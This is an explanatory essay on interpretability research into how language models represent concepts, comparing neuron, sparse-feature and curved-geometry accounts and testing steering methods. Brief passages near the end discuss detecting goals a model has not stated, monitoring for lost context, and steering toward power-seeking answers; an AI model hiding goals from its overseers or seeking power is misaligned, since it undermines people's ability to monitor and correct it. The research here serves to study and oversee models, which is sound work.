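Number words were difficult to swap in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a way that doesn't match the vectors for individual number words. The number circles that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama would be an example of the second, but nobody has shown that this is why the swaps failed.

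### Starting from the neurons

J-lens vectors and sparse features are both directions that researchers construct. Neurons are already part of the model. In an MLP, neuron i always writes along the same vector wᵢ, and only the amount aᵢ depends on the input:

MLP(h) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

In models such as Qwen and Llama, that amount is

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·h) × (uᵢ·h)

where gᵢ and uᵢ are fixed vectors. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, which means that a neuron can also write −wᵢ. The neuron's two signs are known as its poles.

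The standard objection to explaining behaviour with single neurons is superposition, which would mix unrelated concepts in each neuron. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the original evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or data, and 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret.

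Neurons in smaller versions of the network covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata attributes most remaining mixtures in language models to neurons gradually extending what they respond to. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

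A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as a single job. A broad enough job description can cover almost any set of examples.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the claim easier to test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Like Cammarata, they work at Goodfire, which also published the strong case for geometry. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%.

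AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron's behaviour. Another model, given only the description, could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This second test is harder because it requires predicting how active the neuron is at each token. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

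### How few neurons is a small number?

A small rise in loss does not guarantee that the remaining neurons explain what the model does. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes a related point about measuring how much an intervention changes a model's output. If someone destroyed 95% of the circuits in GPT-4, the remaining 5% might still predict the most common tokens well, but the missing circuits could be the ones that handle rare or difficult cases.

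testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, applies a similar concern to the choice of prompts. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not work there.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons that the model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons. Three other families showed smaller increases.

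The figure for the Goodfire model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared MLP block that processes every token. Including this block raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, some of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted into experts. Grouping the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective.

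A particular task may still require few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. They also found neurons that represented the intermediate steps of two-step factual questions. They report that a computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse-autoencoder features, without training an autoencoder. These results support the neuron account better than the total loss does, because they link particular neurons to particular behaviours.

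### What a neuron writes

Researchers usually describe a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at how each neuron affects the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John.

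In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When the researchers moved neuron outputs from one layer to another, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The 1% figure describes single moments, so more than 1% of neurons could have multiple functions. A neuron could add one concept in one text and, by changing sign, a different one in another.

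Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable. They also report that neuron output vectors steer models about as well as directions found by training.

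Measurements in Claude also indicate that single neurons have little influence by themselves. Gurnee and colleagues compared how strongly the next MLP responds to different vectors of equal length. In the middle layers, it amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random ones, but neuron outputs no more than random ones. Later layers may therefore respond mainly to the combined output of many neurons. However, the test used each vector in isolation, and an MLP may respond differently when other information is present.

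Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to identify what each neuron writes, so the single-neuron account is not independent of the account based on directions. A neuron that moved an activation along the counting curve might appear to write nothing meaningful, because the count doesn't show up among the word directions during line breaking.

Neurons also belong to the MLP, while much of the line-break mechanism is in attention, so a complete list of neurons would leave out the attention heads that count the characters and compare the count with the line width. The neuron account fits the entropy neurons in GPT-2 better, but their effect still depends on a geometric quantity, the length of the activation vector.

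### Sparse features on a curve

Bhalla and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. In compact capture, a small group of features spans the whole curve. In shattering, many features each cover a short stretch. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which no small group contains the curve and no single feature marks a clear stretch of it.

The circle of months shows why training can favour shattering. Place the months 30 degrees apart at a distance of 1 from the centre. A sparse autoencoder can use only positive feature strengths, so it needs at least three directions to reach every part of the plane. Three, four or twelve evenly spaced directions can all reproduce the months exactly:

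| Number of features | Months that activate each feature | Average total strength per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.24 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.00 |

The training penalty is proportional to the total strength, so it is lowest with twelve features. An autoencoder with many features tends to give each month its own, while a smaller one may use three or four for the months and the rest for other concepts. The number of month features depends on the autoencoder's size and penalty as well as on the model, so finding twelve doesn't show that the model stores twelve separate concepts.

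Bhalla and colleagues group the features to recover the whole curve, instead of interpreting them one at a time. In the example, the features for neighbouring months have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.87, while the features for January and July point in opposite directions and are never active together. A method could find the full circle by following the chain of neighbours, even though comparing only January with July would put them in different groups.

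Real features, such as the place-cell-like ones for Claude's character count, overlap more than these. Labels are a greater risk, because someone who read the spelling-based labels on Goodfire's curve of near-rhymes one by one might never suspect that the words lie on one curve.

More training won't necessarily reveal one correct set of features. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that the features are not unique even when an autoencoder reproduces the activations perfectly at a fixed level of sparsity. Bushnaq further argues that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. A good reconstruction therefore isn't enough to decide between features and a curve, since both can describe the same points.

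### A map that fits anything

Curves have a similar problem, because a flexible method can find almost any structure. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) examines a common test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, change the same variable in the network and the algorithm, and check whether the outputs still agree.

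Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The proof requires different inputs to produce different activations. Suppose four prompts produce the activations 0.12, 0.31, 0.74 and 0.95, and the algorithm assigns them the values A, B, A and B. No single threshold separates A from B, but a lookup table does. To change A to B, the map can look up an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, so the test succeeds because of the lookup.

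Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Their flexible maps matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for this task, with 100% accuracy on the intervention test, even though the random models could not do the task themselves.

Restricting the map to straight lines and flat planes makes such a result less likely, but it assumes that the representation is linear, which is part of what the researchers want to find out. If a model used a curved representation, a linear map could miss it. A curved map might find it, but might also show curvature that isn't in the model.

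Linear methods can also mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can give plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives.

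Researchers have more freedom under some of the rival accounts than others. They can study neurons without a map, although they must use judgement to describe them in words. The J-lens comes from a fixed calculation that doesn't use the answers to the task being studied. Sparse autoencoders and fitted curves have more adjustable parts, though in the belief-state experiments researchers limited this freedom by specifying the shape in advance.

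### Predictions that differ

The accounts often describe the same activation in different coordinates. For example, the position of a month can be described as a point on a circle, a few active features, or the combined output of attention heads and neurons. We can compare these descriptions by testing whether one predicts something that another leaves unexplained.

When a model compares character count with line width, the curve description predicts a pattern that the feature description can record only after someone has measured it. Suppose ten features represent the count and ten represent the width. An attention head's response then depends on 100 numbers, one for each pair of features. If the features are unrelated, these numbers could follow any pattern. If the features lie on two matching curves that the head rotates, the response should depend almost entirely on how many characters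 are left, regardless of whether the line is 50 or 80 characters wide.

The two descriptions also suggest different interventions. Removing the features for counts from 40 to 45 should mainly worsen predictions in that range. Changing the head's rotation should shift line breaks equally at every width. A shift at only some widths would be evidence for a collection of separate rules. Researchers have not reported the rotation test.

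For planned words, using a curve has not yet let researchers predict any behaviour that directions don't also explain. A direction for each word or sound is the simpler explanation unless the distances between possible rhymes also affect what the model writes.

In another test, this one involving uncertainty, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude an artificial word made by mixing the input vectors of two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". As they changed the proportions, the activation in early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other.

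A belief state would instead remain between two possibilities when the evidence was balanced. But a mixed input vector differs from ordinary evidence because no real text contains a word that is half France and half China. The experiment on Monday and Tuesday used normal sentences, and the activations also stayed near one day or the other. Researchers could give a model clues that make France 50, 70 or 90% likely, and check whether its activations in the middle layers move by matching amounts. If they did, and if researchers could then move the activations further and change the model's predictions by the right amount, distances between the two countries in activation space would have a meaning that a list of active words doesn't capture.

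## What would knowing the geometry make possible?

Distances between activations would be of wide practical interest if they helped people to predict and control what a model does. Goodfire argues that they will, and that nobody can fully understand a network without knowing its geometry. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its argument has four steps:

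1. A computation takes in representations and produces new ones, as a program does when it adds items to a list or removes them.
2. Nobody can therefore fully understand a computation without understanding its representations.
3. In a neural network, the representations are geometric structures.
4. Someone who fully understood both the representations and the computations would know exactly when a model will fail, and could debug it, audit it and improve its training.

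The first step is hard to dispute, and Llama's month arithmetic is an example of why it matters. The model adds numbers that it represents on other circles, but anyone who knew only about the month circle would guess that the model moves around it.

The second step depends on the word "fully". A programmer can explain how a sorting algorithm works without knowing how the computer stores numbers, but some failures depend on the storage. For example, a computer that stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 in eight bits may add 1 to 127 and get −128, which doesn't follow from the ordinary rules of addition. Similarly, we might be able to describe most of a model's behaviour without knowing its geometry, but need the geometry to explain certain mistakes.

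The third step is trivially true if any arrangement of points counts as geometric. If "geometric" means curved, it is true only of some representations, since directions are enough to steer refusal and planned rhymes. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of an activation comes from straight representations and how much from curved ones. Their method projects the activation onto the tangent, the flat line or surface that touches a curve at one point. If a concept is a straight line from the origin, the tangent is the line itself, so the projection changes nothing. If a concept is a circle around the origin, the tangent at (1, 0) is vertical, so projecting that point onto the tangent's direction gives (0, 0). The projection therefore keeps the straight parts of an activation and removes most of the curved ones.

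They checked this on a small network trained both to add numbers on a 53-hour clock and to reproduce a short list of numbers. Keeping only the straight part preserved the list but left addition no better than guessing, and keeping only the curved part did the reverse. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the straight part held most of the content the J-lens could read, except in some artificial tasks with known curves. But the J-lens is designed to detect words, and it missed the character count that Claude uses to break lines. This method may therefore underestimate the curved part.

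A partial description of the geometry may also be enough for many purposes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are directions "almost certainly false", but recommends continuing to use directions because they work for some concepts over a useful range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models how a network loses capability as steering pushes its activations away from their usual region. The formula includes the distance and the rate of decline without specifying the region's exact shape. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know how hard they can steer a model.

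The fourth step is about complete understanding, which nobody has of any language model. Researchers can test a more modest version by checking whether knowing the shape of one concept lets them control it better.

### Matching curves in activations and answers

Wurgaft and colleagues at Goodfire and several universities ran the most direct test so far. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, reduced the averages to 64 dimensions with PCA and fitted a smooth curve through them.

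They then fitted a second curve to the model's answers. For weekdays, each answer consists of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. These also form a loop, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to the right one. To measure how far apart two answers p and q are, the researchers used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

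which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 if p and q have no outcome in common. The table shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the curve of answers.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

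The near-perfect match is less surprising than it looks, because the length of a path along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighbours. The path from age 20 to age 60 has forty steps in both spaces, whatever the shape of either curve. Two unrelated random walks with steps of roughly equal length would match almost as well. Straight-line distances match less well largely because they stop growing once two values are far apart, as happens on a horseshoe-shaped curve.

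### Steering along the curve

The interventions are better evidence. The researchers moved activations from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the model's answer at each step. They measured the distance from each answer p to the nearest point q on the curve of answers the model gives without steering, using −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), and added up the 50 distances. A lower total means the answers stayed closer to the model's normal ones.

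| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight line deviated 2.8 times as much. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day or month.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the curve of answers and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, and the paths it found bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the paths matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24. The search was not given the activation curve, so this is good evidence that the bend matters for producing those answers.

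Whether the curved path is better depends on the purpose. The curve is better for changing the day gradually. Halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday, a model might divide its probability between those two days, which counts as unnatural under the score because the model doesn't normally answer these questions that way. But that would be the right answer if someone had said that a meeting was on either Monday or Thursday, so the straight line might be better for making the model unsure between two days. The path hardly matters if the goal is only to replace Monday with Thursday.

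The comparison was also uneven because straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve changed only 64 dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and restricted both methods to 64 dimensions. The two methods then scored almost the same. On weekdays, the curve scored 0.1011 and the straight line scored 0.1014. The curve did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages.

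Neither method steered the model well, so this result can't show which path is better. The intended day was the most likely token at the end of only 29% of the weekday paths. A fairer test would let both methods replace the whole activation.

### A metric based on behaviour

Oozeer and colleagues got better results by measuring distance differently. A metric is a rule for the length of a small step, and the rule can vary from place to place. Under the ordinary metric, the shortest path between two activations is a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues proposed an alternative, the pullback metric, in which the length of a step is the amount by which it changes the model's answer. If we describe each answer by the square roots of its probabilities, the metric is

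G = JᵀJ + εI

where J is the Jacobian from the activation to these square roots. The term εI adds a small cost in every direction, so that steps with no effect on the answer still have some length. The length of a small step δ is √(δᵀGδ).

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x and y, and the model chooses between Monday and Tuesday. The logit for Monday exceeds the logit for Tuesday by x, and y has no effect. If p is the probability of Monday and we ignore ε, the entry of G for x is p(1 − p)/4 and all the others are zero. At x = 0, the model is undecided (p = 0.5), and increasing x by 0.1 is a step of length 0.025. At x = 4, the model is 98% sure of Monday, and the same increase has length 0.0066. Increasing y by 0.1 has length zero. The Euclidean distance is the same for all three steps, although the first changes the answer almost four times as much as the second, as measured by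 G, and the third doesn't change it.

For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues calculated this metric by differentiating through the model's last three layers. They also trained a small network to approximate it with much less computation. Both versions had a deviation score of 0.0085, about a twelfth of the scores for the fitted curve and the straight line, and reached the intended day in 76% of cases. However, both replaced the whole activation, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. The network requires a list of possible answers, but the prompts don't have to be labeled or the answers put in order.

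On letters and ages, its paths gave more probability to the target but strayed further from normal answers than the other two methods. Its paths also passed through only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the fitted curve. This makes sense because the shortest route from one answer to another is to mix the two directly, skipping those in between. Wurgaft and colleagues got ordered paths because they measured distance along the curve of normal answers, which they had fitted using the known order.

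### Straight lines and the car in the valley

In Goodfire's car simulation, one part of the network compresses each image into 64 numbers, and a second part combines these with an action, such as accelerating left or right, to predict the next image. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curve through the average activations for 100 ranges of the car's position. Steering the activations along this curve moved the car smoothly, while steering them in a straight line made it blur or jump, and the shape of the curve helps to explain the jumps.

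The curve folds back on itself, so the activations for a car at the left wall are close to those for a car near the goal on the right. Straight-line distances between activations are therefore almost uncorrelated with distances along the curve (a correlation of 0.06). A single "move right" vector can't work in such a network, because the direction that moves the car right differs from one part of the curve to another.

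The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along a curve of behaviour. But "behaviour" here means probabilities that the researchers calculated from the activations, so close agreement was likely. The predicted images are better evidence because the network produces them.

### Concepts without labels

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the correct value for every input, and in the language tasks they could read it from the next token. They would have neither advantage when studying a plan, a doubt about an argument or the mood of a story. They would need examples in which little else varies, a way to order them, and a measure of behaviour over whole passages. They would also have to intervene before the model has finished using the quantity, probably earlier than layer 28 of 32. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that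 they haven't tested abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, and that these may require something other than a single curve.

Personality is one such concept. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three open models about 2,000 character descriptions and recorded each model's average activation while it answered 40 questions in character. They linked each character to its nearest neighbours and used the shortest route through these links in place of a labelled curve. They then used the distances to predict which of two characters behaved more like a third. In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from straight-line distance were correct 62.1% of the time, and those from distance along the route were correct 68.2% of the time. About a third of this improvement came from giving more weight to directions in which characters rarely differ, which doesn't require a curve.

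Steering along these routes helped most for the quarter of pairs with the most curved routes, and made little difference where the routes were nearly straight. Human raters gave the resulting dialogues 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.41 for straight-line steering. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two smaller models. Its curved method did better on most behaviours, such as choosing power-seeking answers, while straight-line steering did slightly better on some. In artificial data, the curved method's advantage grew with the curvature. Researchers could therefore measure how much a space bends before deciding whether to steer along a curve.

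A broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging for steering of any kind. It tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with up to 500 concepts. The methods included adding a difference between averages, rotating activations along a sphere, and describing the concept in the prompt. No method that changed activations expressed a concept more strongly than the prompt did without causing more side effects, such as less fluent text or lower scores on other tasks. The study didn't include curves fitted to individual concepts, but a good prompt is the baseline they would have to beat. One advantage of steering is that its strength is easy to adjust.

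### Practical uses

Researchers hope to use the geometry to detect goals that a model hasn't stated. They have already found some planned rhymes and unspoken intermediate concepts, but they used directions and features to do so, and what they found was only one line or one step ahead. To detect a hidden goal in a long task, they would need examples in which they already knew the goal, so the labelling problem applies here too.

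Linear probes can already read a model's confidence on factual questions with moderate success. A curved surface might also offer a way to adjust confidence separately from the answer. When Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday, the activations formed a stack of rings, one for each range of numbers added. Steering around a ring moved the answer through the days of the week in order, and the model was less certain on the rings for larger numbers. The researchers suggest using this structure to calibrate confidence, but they don't report testing the idea by moving an activation from one ring to another.

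Detecting when a model has lost track of context is still mostly a proposal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B's information about where a fact was mentioned became less precise as the text grew longer. A monitor, which they did not build, could check whether the activation before an answer still points to the right fact and, if not, have the model reread the passage.

There is more evidence that steering can change one property without disturbing others. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to the activations for 25 words that a prompt had arranged in a grid. Steering along one coordinate changed the row and left the column nearly unchanged, although the researchers had supplied the coordinates. Sarfati and colleagues shifted a predicted mean without widening the spread by steering along a curve.

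*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to limit side effects without fitting a curve. It uses a version of the pullback metric, G, calculated from the model itself, under which a small step δ changes the prediction by about ½δᵀGδ. If q is the direction in which a concept increases fastest, the method moves the activation along G⁻¹q instead of q.

Suppose q is (1, 1) and G has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the prediction is far more sensitive to the first number than to the second. To raise the concept by 1, we could add 0.5 to both numbers, which changes the prediction by 0.53. Or we could follow G⁻¹q and add 0.06 to the first and 0.94 to the second. This raises the concept by the same amount but changes the prediction by only 0.12.

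Wang and colleagues tested the method on verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs". In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, five existing steering methods typically changed the probabilities of unrelated words 1.8 to 3.6 times as much as this method did, at least in early and middle layers. Replacing only G with the ordinary metric multiplied the unwanted change by 1.8 in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen. G made no significant difference in the deepest layers they tested.

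A verb ending is much simpler than a belief, and the researchers measured side effects only on the next token. Changing a belief should also change what follows from it. If someone edits a model's activations to represent Ben as having the key instead of Anna, the model's answer about who can open the door should also change from Anna to Ben. The best edit is therefore not always the one that changes the least, and researchers would have to test answers about both the key and the door to judge it.
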